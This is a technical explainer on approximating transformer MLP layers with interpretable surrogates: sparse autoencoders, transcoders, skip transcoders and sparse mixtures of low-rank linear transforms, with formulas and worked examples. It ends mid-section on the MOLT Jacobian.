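# Approximating MLP layers with sparse, input-dependent low-rank linear maps

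## MLP layers and the sparse models used to explain them

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and updates these vectors block by block to predict the next token. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Researchers still struggle to explain what a trained MLP layer computes, even though its formula is short.

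Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer such networks. One method is to train a surrogate, a simpler or sparser layer that reproduces the original's outputs, and study that instead. Most surrogates consist of many units that each handle a single direction in the vector space. A newer family uses small matrices that are each active for only some inputs. The main example is the sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2025.

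### The residual stream and the MLP layer

The usual picture of a transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021). Each token has a residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream by adding its output. Ignoring normalisation, an MLP layer changes the stream from $x$ to $x + \text{MLP}(x)$. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

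An ordinary MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the vector $x$ into a wider space, typically four times as wide as the stream. The function $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back. A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. GELU is a similar but smooth function. Without $\phi$, the layer would reduce to a single fixed matrix. Each coordinate of the wide space is a neuron. A neuron takes the dot product of $x$ with its row of $W_{\text{in}}$, applies $\phi$, multiplies its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ by the result, and adds that to the output.

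Newer models mostly use a gated version:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Each neuron now takes two dot products with the input and multiplies one by a nonlinear function of the other, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several such layers with ordinary ones. A gated layer has three weight matrices where the ordinary layer has two, so he cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count level. The gated layers still predicted held-out text better: the best variant reached a log-perplexity of 1.633 against 1.677 for ReLU (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". The variant called SwiGLU, in which $\phi(z)$ is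 $z$ times its own sigmoid, is now the most common, and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the model families with it.

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues made their early progress on models without MLP layers, and they called this omission a major weakness of their work.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to explain an MLP layer by looking at what makes each neuron fire. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

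The favoured explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is French". A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This overlap causes little error when features are sparse and the readout is nonlinear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case. Two independent features are each on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0), and the network stores both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ the second, except when both are on, because $h$ is then zero. With $p = 0.01$, that happens on one input in 10,000. A purely linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features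 are.

However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another way this can happen. Suppose four mutually exclusive contexts each predict a different next token, and the network has one neuron, which is either on or off. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one context and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

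The case against neurons as units of explanation also looks weaker than it did in 2023. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that a neuron's strongest activations are about as coherent as those of learned features, and that coherence falls when weaker activations are included. Most work between 2023 and 2026 had already abandoned neurons and looked for better units.

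### Sparse autoencoders model what activations contain

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for those units in the activations, the vectors that pass through the network. It approximates a vector $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + c_i).$$

Each unit $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how strongly the unit fires, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which the unit adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its activation $f_i(x)$. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The set of decoder vectors, called the dictionary, can contain many more vectors than $x$ has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units on them.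 Many of the units had a clear meaning that no single neuron had. Each unit is a single-direction feature, a unit of analysis tied to one vector.

An SAE describes the vectors at one place in the network but doesn't explain how a layer turns one vector into the next. Suppose a researcher fits one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and finds that on some input a "Polish surnames" feature before the layer causes a certain feature after it to fire. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses this example to show that little can be inferred about other inputs from such a finding. English surnames might have the same effect on other inputs, or Polish surnames might sometimes have none. The strength of the connection changes from input to input because all the layer's neurons lie between the two features, each with its own nonlinearity.

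### Transcoders model what a layer computes

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the layer itself. Others had floated the idea before, but theirs was the first detailed study. A transcoder takes the MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

In form this is an ordinary ReLU MLP. It differs in being far wider than the original and in having few units active at a time, which the training loss brings about:

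$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|z(x)\|_1.$$

The first term penalises differences from the original layer's output, the second penalises activity, and the constant $\lambda_1$ sets their relative weight. Later designs often control sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the $k$ largest activations.

The gain is in tracing computations across layers. When unit $i$ in an early transcoder fires, its direct contribution to the input of unit $j$ in a later one is

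$$z_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e_j),$$

where $d_i$ is the early unit's decoder vector and $e_j$ the later unit's encoder vector. Only the first factor depends on the text. The second comes from the weights and is the same for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by working out what a unit in the small model GPT-2 responds to without looking at any text that activates it. From its connections alone they guessed that the unit fires on semicolons inside parenthetical citations, and the examples then bore them out.

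Transcoder units seem about as readable as SAE units: in a blind comparison, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder units and 38 of 50 SAE units. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs at a given sparsity on three models, but they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders. Shi and colleagues cite a release of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B in which SAEs were more accurate at all six layers compared. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers a cleaner test, using a model whose MLP output is by construction a sparse sum of known vectors. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its decoder vectors matched the true ones 52.6 percent better by cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions align). However, transcoders assume this kind of sparsity, which an ordinary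 MLP layer may not have.

Transcoders have since grown larger, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes per-layer transcoders with 163,840 units each. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose units read at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When these replaced every MLP layer in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of a set of test prompts. They also warn that a surrogate can produce the right outputs by a different mechanism. They call a surrogate mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the original, and they test for this by perturbing both models and comparing the effects.

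Three quantities recur in comparisons of surrogates:

- **L0** is the average number of units active on one input. A lower L0 means fewer parts to inspect.
- **Reconstruction error** is the squared difference between the surrogate's output and the layer's. Researchers often divide it by the variance of the layer's output to get the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a surrogate that always returns the average output.
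- **Replacement loss** is the damage to the whole model's predictions when the surrogate takes the layer's place. Dunefsky and colleagues measure it as the rise in next-token prediction loss; others use the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move.

### Splitting and absorption

Sparse dictionaries have two well-known faults. The first is feature splitting, in which one unit of a small dictionary becomes several narrower units in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a single unit for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) in a dictionary of 512 units. With 4,096 units there were three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode readable text. The researchers had not expected the third, but it reflected a real distinction, so splitting can be informative. It can also be an artefact. Shi and colleagues cite a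 constructed case in which the data come from exactly two clusters, yet a random dictionary of 1,000 units scores better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. Transcoders probably split features too. In one comparison that the survey describes, the number of transcoder units in use kept rising with the size of the dictionary, whereas it would have levelled off if there were a fixed stock of true features.

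Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) studied SAE units that seem to track the first letter of a word, and found that they stay off for some words that begin with that letter. The sparsity penalty explains why. "Short" always begins with S, so a dictionary that represents both features separately activates two units for it, and both add to the penalty. If the "short" unit's decoder vector also includes the "begins with S" direction, the S unit can stay off, which gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the "short" unit on that word reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the raw scores behind its output probabilities), while removing any other unit changed it by less than 0.5.

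A researcher who reads the S unit's top examples would see what looks like a reliable detector and miss the gaps. Chanin and colleagues found that tuning the SAE only partly helps. The later Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the vector on their own. Shi and colleagues report that it cut measured absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. Nearly all these figures come from first-letter spelling, which *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses to test for both faults, so nobody knows how common absorption is among more important features.

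### Directions and linear maps

The alternative to a direction is a matrix of limited rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to. A $d \times d$ matrix of rank $r$ factors into $UV$, where $V$ is $r \times d$ and reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $U$ is $d \times r$ and builds the output from those numbers. With $d = 3$ and $r = 2$, for instance:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&-1\\1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

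The third coordinate of this matrix's output is always the sum of the first two, so every output lies on one plane. Low rank also saves parameters when $d$ is large. At $d = 1{,}000$, a full matrix has a million entries, while the two factors of a rank-10 matrix have 20,000 in total.

A smooth MLP layer is approximately linear near any input $x$, so a matrix can describe how it responds to small changes in $x$. This matrix is the Jacobian at $x$, which contains the first derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Multiplying it by a small change in $x$ gives approximately the change in the output.

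Ignoring biases, an active transcoder unit contributes a rank-one matrix, which takes one number from the input and writes along one direction. This suits a computation like "if the text is French, make French words more likely", but it suits others less well. For example, rotating a plane by a fixed angle is a single rank-two matrix, which a transcoder has to assemble from separate units, none of which is a rotation. If layers perform many operations of this kind, a list of single-direction features could reproduce the outputs accurately and still hide what the layer does. This raises the question of whether the unit of explanation can be a small linear map instead of a direction.

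## An MLP as a different linear map for each input

Once we know which neurons in a ReLU layer are on (above zero) for a given input, the rest of the layer's computation is ordinary matrix multiplication. The layer therefore applies a linear map to each input, and the map depends on which neurons are on. Every surrogate that uses matrices instead of directions starts from this fact.

### One map per activation pattern

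Take a ReLU layer without biases, and let $M(x)$ be the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for each neuron that is on at input $x$ and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Then

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,M(x)\,W_{\text{in}}\,x = A(x)\,x.$$

The effective map at $x$ is the matrix $A(x)$, a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each active neuron. The activation pattern is the list of active neurons, and all inputs with the same pattern share the same map. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) gives the general version, with biases and several layers. Each pattern has an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector), and the inputs that share a pattern fill a convex region with flat sides.

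A layer with two inputs and three neurons shows how this works:

$$W_{\text{in}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{out}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The neurons read $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and the third writes to both outputs. At $x=(3,1)$ all three are on, and the effective map is

$$A(x)=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives the output $(5,3)$. At $x=(1,3)$ the third neuron is off, the effective map is the identity, and the output is $(1,3)$. The whole layer consists of six such maps:

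| Region | Neurons on | Output | Rank of $A(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1>x_2>0$ | 1, 2, 3 | $(2x_1-x_2,\;x_1)$ | 2 |
| $x_2>x_1>0$ | 1, 2 | $(x_1,\;x_2)$ | 2 |
| $x_2>0>x_1$ | 2 | $(0,\;x_2)$ | 1 |
| $0>x_2>x_1$ | none | $(0,\;0)$ | 0 |
| $0>x_1>x_2$ | 3 | $(x_1-x_2,\;x_1-x_2)$ | 1 |
| $x_1>0>x_2$ | 1, 3 | $(2x_1-x_2,\;x_1-x_2)$ | 2 |

Only six of the three neurons' eight on-off combinations can occur. For example, $x_1-x_2$ can't be positive when $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ is positive. The output doesn't jump at the borders, because a neuron contributes zero where it switches. Crossing a border changes the map by a rank-one matrix.

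### The effective map and the Jacobian

Inside one of these regions, multiplying $A(x)$ by $x$ gives the output, and multiplying it by a small change in $x$ gives the change in the output, so $A(x)$ is also the Jacobian. With smooth or gated activations, no single matrix has both properties.

When SwiGLU's $\phi(z)=z\,\sigma(z)$ replaces ReLU, the effective map has the sigmoid $\sigma(z)$ where a ReLU layer has a 0 or a 1, and the Jacobian has the slope $\phi'(z)$ there. At $z=-2$, $\sigma(z)$ is 0.12 and $\phi'(z)$ is −0.09, so the two factors have opposite signs.

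In a gated layer, one way to get an effective map is to hold the gate's values fixed:

$$A(x)=W_{\text{down}}\,\text{diag}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big)\,W_{\text{up}}.$$

The Jacobian has a second term, because a change in $x$ also changes the gate:

$$J(x)=A(x)+W_{\text{down}}\,\text{diag}\big(\phi'(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)\,W_{\text{gate}}.$$

The simplest example is a neuron that computes $x_1x_2$. At $(2,3)$ its output is 6. Holding $x_1$ at 2 gives the map $(0,\,2)$, and holding $x_2$ at 3 gives $(3,\,0)$. Both maps return 6 at this input. The Jacobian is $(3,\,2)$, and multiplying it by the input gives 12, twice the true output. But the Jacobian correctly gives the effect of small changes. If $x_1$ rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.3, whereas the map $(0,\,2)$ gives no change.

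Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this kind of freezing to whole language models, including their attention and normalisation layers. For models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, the resulting matrices reproduced the final output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce it. Each set of matrices is valid for only one input sequence, and the correct matrices for nearby input vectors are very different. Golden argues that this matters little because a model only receives vectors from a fixed list of tokens. That is reasonable for the whole model, but an MLP layer in the middle receives vectors that change with the context.

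The accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. For any nonzero input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$ turns $x$ into exactly $y$ without explaining how the layer produced it. An effective map is informative only if it comes from the layer's own weights, as Golden's does, or if it also works on other inputs. Golden tested whether maps work on other inputs in a small pilot, which computed maps on a phrase like "The Golden Gate" and blended them into three models' processing of unrelated prompts. This made the models write about the bridge.

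### How many maps a trained layer uses

Even a small MLP layer can have too many maps for a researcher to list. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, counted the activation patterns in a transformer with two layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream and 256 bias-free ReLU neurons in each MLP layer. The model reads strings made of three kinds of bracket and tracks each bracket's type, the nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. In 220,738 samples, the first MLP layer had 67,313 different patterns and the second had 145,834. That is an average of 3.3 samples per pattern in the first layer and 1.5 in the second, so a larger sample would probably contain many more patterns. In principle, 256 bias-free ReLU neurons reading from 64 dimensions allow about $10^{61}$ patterns.

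The task doesn't require this variety. McCann's hand-written solution used 15 MLP neurons, while the trained model used all 256 in both layers. Counting patterns also exaggerates the number of meaningfully different maps, because if two patterns differ in one neuron, their maps differ by a rank-one matrix, which may be tiny.

Cheng and colleagues therefore merge patterns. They train a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deeper network, record which hidden neurons are on for each input, group these patterns into a few clusters, and fit one linear model to each cluster. On tabular and image data, the resulting model was about as accurate as similar surrogates. In an idealised setting, they also found that using more clusters fits the function better but makes a small change to an input more likely to move it to another cluster. The result may not carry over to a language model's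 MLP layer, because these models predict a label or a number, while the layer's output has hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, keep a separate map for each input but summarise it as a vector, which they call a centroid. The centroid is the sum of the rows of the Jacobian:

$$\mu(x)=J(x)^{\top}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Researchers can then use centroids in place of activations in their usual tools. In one test, Walker and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of clothes that they had coloured artificially, and varied how well the colour predicted the class. A linear classifier could read the colour from the network's activations even when colour was irrelevant to the task. It could read the colour from centroids only to the extent that colour was useful. This is good evidence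 that local maps carry information about what a network uses, and not just about what it stores.

The evidence from language models is more limited. Earlier work had found a neuron in GPT-2 Large that promotes the word "an". On one prompt, a score based on centroids ranked this neuron above about 99.8 percent of the neurons in its layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Walker and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to separate likely from unlikely text. These classifiers transferred better to true and false statements when they used centroids.

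But a centroid leaves out too much to explain what a layer does. For example, the identity map and the map that swaps two coordinates both have the centroid $(1,1)$. The choice of $\mathbf{1}$ is also arbitrary when the output goes to the residual stream. McCann found that the residual streams of independently trained models differ by what looks like a random rotation, so the direction of $\mathbf{1}$ probably has no special meaning. Centroids can help researchers find inputs that a layer treats alike, but they still need the matrix to learn what the layer does to those inputs.

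### The rank limit on transcoders

A transcoder is itself a ReLU MLP, so the same derivation applies to it. If $k$ of its units are active at $x$, its Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x)=\sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,e_i^{\top}.$$

The biases drop out because they do not depend on $x$. For a small change $v$ in the input, the output changes by $\sum_i (e_i\cdot v)\,d_i$. This is a combination of the same $k$ decoder vectors for every $v$, so the Jacobian has rank at most $k$. The result also holds for transcoders that keep only the $k$ largest activations, because a small enough change in the input does not affect which activations are kept. The average rank over inputs is at most L0.

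A transcoder with 32 active units can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the original MLP layer's Jacobian can have rank 768, the full dimension of the stream, because the layer has 3,072 neurons and the slope of their GELU activation is almost never exactly zero. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2025) points out that with $k$ active units, a transcoder's output (biases aside) lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace, which may make the original layer hard to copy when $k$ is small. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen et al.) cites the rank limit as a reason why its MOLTs, whose active units are matrices, match the original layer's Jacobian better than transcoders do.

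How much the limit costs depends on the original Jacobian's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along different directions. If $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ are these values, the highest cosine similarity that any matrix of rank $k$ can have with the Jacobian is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+\dots+s_k^2}{s_1^2+\dots+s_d^2}}.$$

If all 768 values were equal, 32 active units could reach a similarity of only 0.20. If the largest 32 values accounted for 90 percent of the sum of squares, 32 units could reach 0.95. Golden found that the effective maps of whole models have a few dominant directions, which is encouraging for low-rank methods. The maps of individual layers were less uniform, with a large peak in dimensionality near the end of the network.

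The limit applies only to how a transcoder's output responds to small changes in its input. A single well-placed unit is enough to produce the right output on a given input, and large changes can switch other units on. A transcoder could therefore predict outputs well on ordinary text and still respond wrongly when a researcher changes the input slightly.

### Adding one fixed map

A design from January 2025, the skip transcoder, gets around the rank limit by adding a single matrix $S$ that acts on every input:

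$$\text{SkipTC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x)+b_{\text{dec}}+Sx.$$

The Jacobian is now $S$ plus the transcoder's low-rank part, so it can have full rank. Oldfield and colleagues trained transcoders with 32 units for each dimension of the stream, and the skip matrix added only about 1.6 percent to the number of weights. For Llama 3.2 3B, the total rose from 604 million to 614 million. If training succeeds, a skip transcoder should fit at least as well as an ordinary one, since setting $S$ to zero makes them the same.

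Oldfield and colleagues also credit the skip transcoder work with showing that transcoder units are more interpretable than SAE units, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had found the two nearly tied. Oldfield's team used skip transcoders as a baseline for their own Mixture of Decoders (MxD), whose active units are full-rank matrices. On four language models, MxDs preserved next-token predictions better at every sparsity level tested, with fewer parameters. This suggests that one fixed map recovers only part of what a transcoder misses. However, MxDs also keep a dense layer of nonlinear neurons, which could explain some of their advantage.

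A fixed map can't depend on context. Suppose that a layer rotates a plane by 90 degrees in one context and by −90 degrees in another, and that the two contexts are equally common and have the same spread of inputs. The two rotations average to zero, so the best single linear map is zero, and the sparse units have to produce the whole output. The fixed map also can't account for changes in the layer's Jacobian between inputs. When one subtracts the skip transcoder's Jacobian at one input from its Jacobian at another, $S$ cancels. With 32 active units on each input, the difference has rank at most 64, however much the original layer's behaviour changes between the two.

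The skip matrix is also hard to interpret. For Llama 3.2 3B, it has more than nine million entries, and because it is active on every input, there are no particular examples from which to guess its purpose.

### How far one map goes in real models

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured how well a single linear map can replace an MLP layer outright. For each layer, Balogh fitted a matrix and a constant vector to the layer's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, put them in place of the layer, and measured the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss). Results varied widely between models and layers:

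| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

Replacing a middle layer with a fixed linear map usually did little harm. The worst case in Pythia-2.8B is the first layer, where a fixed map is useless even though many of the model's other layers are nearly linear.

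A small drop in performance after linear replacement doesn't prove that an MLP layer is close to linear. If the layer adds little to the residual stream, almost any replacement will have a small effect. Balogh raises this possibility for the middle layers but did not compare linear replacement with pruning, which would have helped distinguish linear layers from unimportant ones.

Balogh then added a gate $g$, a logistic classifier that reads the layer's input and chooses between the fitted map and the original layer:

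$$\text{output}(x)=\begin{cases}Wx+b & \text{if } g(x)>0.5,\\ \text{MLP}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In GPT-2 Medium, the gates sent an average of 40 percent of token positions to the linear map. The share ranged from 25 to 56 percent across the layers, with less than a 1 percent rise in perplexity. A share in this range is partly a result of the method, because Balogh normally trained each gate by labelling as safe for the linear map the half of the positions where it raised the prediction loss least. The 40 percent average therefore doesn't show that 40 percent of the computation is linear. The size of the loss increase at each position is more informative. In layer 12, it was 0.003 at the median position but at least 0.45 at the worst 5 percent of positions, so most of the damage comes from a small minority of inputs.

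The gates were poor at identifying that minority, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.61 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Knowing the token didn't help either, because the same word needed the nonlinearity in some contexts and not in others. Balogh listed tokens that seemed to need the full layer in one set of Wikipedia articles, but how much they needed it there had a correlation of only 0.04 with how much they needed it in another set.

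Replacing several layers was harder. Balogh replaced the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium one after another, with brief fine-tuning each time. Perplexity was unchanged after five replacements but 72 percent higher after twelve. In a longer run with four fixed maps, the best version lowered perplexity by 13.5 percent relative to the original model, but fine-tuning the unmodified model lowered it by 14.8 percent. The comparison therefore doesn't support Balogh's conclusion that the four MLP layers had been "actively harmful". Only a version that could mix each linear map with the original layer did better than the fine-tuned original, lowering perplexity by 17.3 percent. That gain was confined to Wikipedia-style text, as perplexity on fiction rose by about 20 percent.

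Balogh also sorted the inputs of each of three layers into 20 clusters and found no cluster in which the linear map was reliably good enough. But Balogh used the same map for every cluster. A surrogate with several gated maps could apply a different one to inputs where the first fails.

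## Sparse mixtures of low-rank linear transforms

A sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) replaces an MLP layer with many linear maps, each with a gate that switches it on for only some inputs. Lindsey and colleagues proposed it in July 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site. They presented it as preliminary work.

The motivation came partly from how the team's transcoders handled addition. They used units that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", which means that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Other research suggests that models represent numbers geometrically, so one simple transformation could compute many sums. Lindsey and colleagues argue that transcoders "shatter" such computations, and that a transcoder large enough to capture everything in a model would probably need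 an astronomical number of units and many more parameters than the model itself.

### The formula

A MOLT computes

$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x.$$

The sum runs over the transforms $t$, and $x$ is the input to the original MLP layer. Each transform has a gate and a matrix $U_tV_t$. The gate takes the dot product of $x$ with the vector $e_t$, subtracts the threshold $b_t$, and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$. If $\phi$ is ReLU, the gate is zero whenever $e_t\cdot x$ is below $b_t$, so the transform adds nothing to the sum. The matrix has rank at most $r_t$, because $V_t$ maps the $d$ coordinates of $x$ to $r_t$ numbers, which $U_t$ then maps to the output.

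The last section described a layer that rotates a plane by 90 degrees in one context and by −90 degrees in another, which no single fixed map can imitate. A MOLT needs two transforms for it. Suppose that $x$ has three coordinates, and that the third is positive in one context and negative in the other. One transform has the gate $\text{ReLU}(x_3)$ and the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

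and the other has the gate $\text{ReLU}(-x_3)$ and the matrix $-W$. For $x=(3,1,1)$ only $W$ is active, and the output is $(-1,3,0)$. For $x=(3,1,-1)$ only $-W$ is active, and the output is $(1,-3,0)$. Each input uses one transform of rank two.

The gate also sets the strength of a transform. If $x_3$ doubles in this example, the output doubles in length but the angle of rotation stays the same. The map from $x$ to $f(x)$ is linear only while the gates are held fixed.

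A rank-one transform computes $\phi(e\cdot x-b)\,(v\cdot x)\,u$, where $v$ and $u$ are vectors. Apart from the threshold, this is a neuron of a gated MLP layer. A rank-32 transform is equivalent to 32 such neurons sharing one gate. Transforms differ more from transcoder units, each of which writes a fixed vector $d_i$ multiplied by its activation. A transform has no constant term, so it can write a fixed vector only if its input has a constant component along some direction.

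### The training objective

Like a transcoder, a MOLT learns to predict the original layer's output from its input. With an L1 penalty, the loss on one input is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\|\text{MLP}(x)-f(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_t\|U_tV_t\|_F\;\phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t).$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the penalty applied to the gate alone, halving a ReLU gate's values and doubling the matrix would halve the penalty without changing the output. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero without switching any transform off. Scaling the penalty by the norm prevents this, much as scaling by the decoder vector's length does for transcoders.

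The norm is also a rough measure of how much a transform writes. If the coordinates of $x$ were uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, the average squared length of $U_tV_tx$ would be exactly $\|U_tV_t\|_F^2$. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so the penalty can overcharge a transform for directions that the input rarely uses. The norm is cheap to compute, because

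$$\|U_tV_t\|_F^2=\text{tr}\big((U_t^\top U_t)(V_tV_t^\top)\big),$$

and both matrices in brackets are only $r_t\times r_t$.

This choice of norm affects how training divides a computation among transforms. A matrix that stretches $r$ perpendicular directions by the same factor $s$ has norm $s\sqrt{r}$. With $s=1$, a transform of rank 512 adds about 22.6 to the L1 penalty per unit of gate activation. Sixteen transforms of rank 32 that together compute the same map add 5.7 each, or about 90.5 in total. The penalty therefore favours the single large transform unless inputs need, on average, fewer than four of the sixteen smaller ones.

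Lindsey and colleagues mention a tanh penalty as an alternative. Shabalin and Piotrowski give a worked version for some of their transcoders, in which each unit costs

$$\tanh\big(4\times\text{activation}\times\text{length of the decoder vector}\big).$$

If the product of activation and decoder length is 0.1, the penalty is 0.38. At 0.5 it is 0.96, and at 1 it is 0.999. Beyond a certain strength, every active unit adds about the same penalty, so the total is close to the number of active units. In a MOLT, where the Frobenius norm replaces the decoder length, the penalty for a strongly active transform of rank 512 would be hardly more than for one of rank 32. Only the researcher's limits on rank would then stop the transforms from growing.

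### Why a transform is not a feature

A transcoder unit is part of both the computation and the representation, because a researcher can treat its decoder vector as a feature of the layer's output. But a transform has no fixed output direction. In the example above, the transform $W$ outputs $(-1,3,0)$ for one input and would output $(-2,0,0)$ for $(0,2,1)$. A researcher who knows only that a transform is active therefore knows which operation the surrogate applied, but not the resulting output.

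For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues call transforms "purely computational objects" and intend them for use with a separate method that describes the vectors before and after the layer, such as an SAE. If the SAE approximates the input as $x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, the contribution of transform $t$ is approximately

$$\phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\Big(U_tV_t\,b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,U_tV_t\,d_i\Big).$$

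Each pair of an input feature and a transform has its own output vector, $U_tV_td_i$. With 10,000 features and 1,000 transforms, there are 10 million such vectors. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that some of them could represent concepts too rare to get their own unit in an SAE, but they had not yet explored this.

They also compare transforms to attention heads. An attention head applies a fixed low-rank matrix to a token's vector and multiplies the result by the attention weight, which depends on the input. A transform does the same within a single token position, using its gate instead of the attention weight.

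A MOLT cannot store an arbitrary association for each of its 10 million pairs, because all the vectors that one transform produces lie in a space of $r_t$ dimensions and must be consistent with a single linear map. A transform needs rank $r$ to reproduce a layer that sends $r$ perpendicular input directions to $r$ unrelated outputs. Its two factors then contain $2dr$ numbers, as many as the encoder and decoder vectors of $r$ transcoder units. A transform therefore saves parameters only if the layer treats related inputs in related ways, as the geometric account of addition implies it does. For a list of unconnected facts, a transform would reduce the number of active units but not the size of the surrogate.

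### The Jacobian and its rank

The Jacobian of a MOLT follows from the product rule. Writing $g_t(x)$ for the gate's value and $g_t'(x)$ for the slope $\phi'(e_t\cdot x-b_t)$, it is

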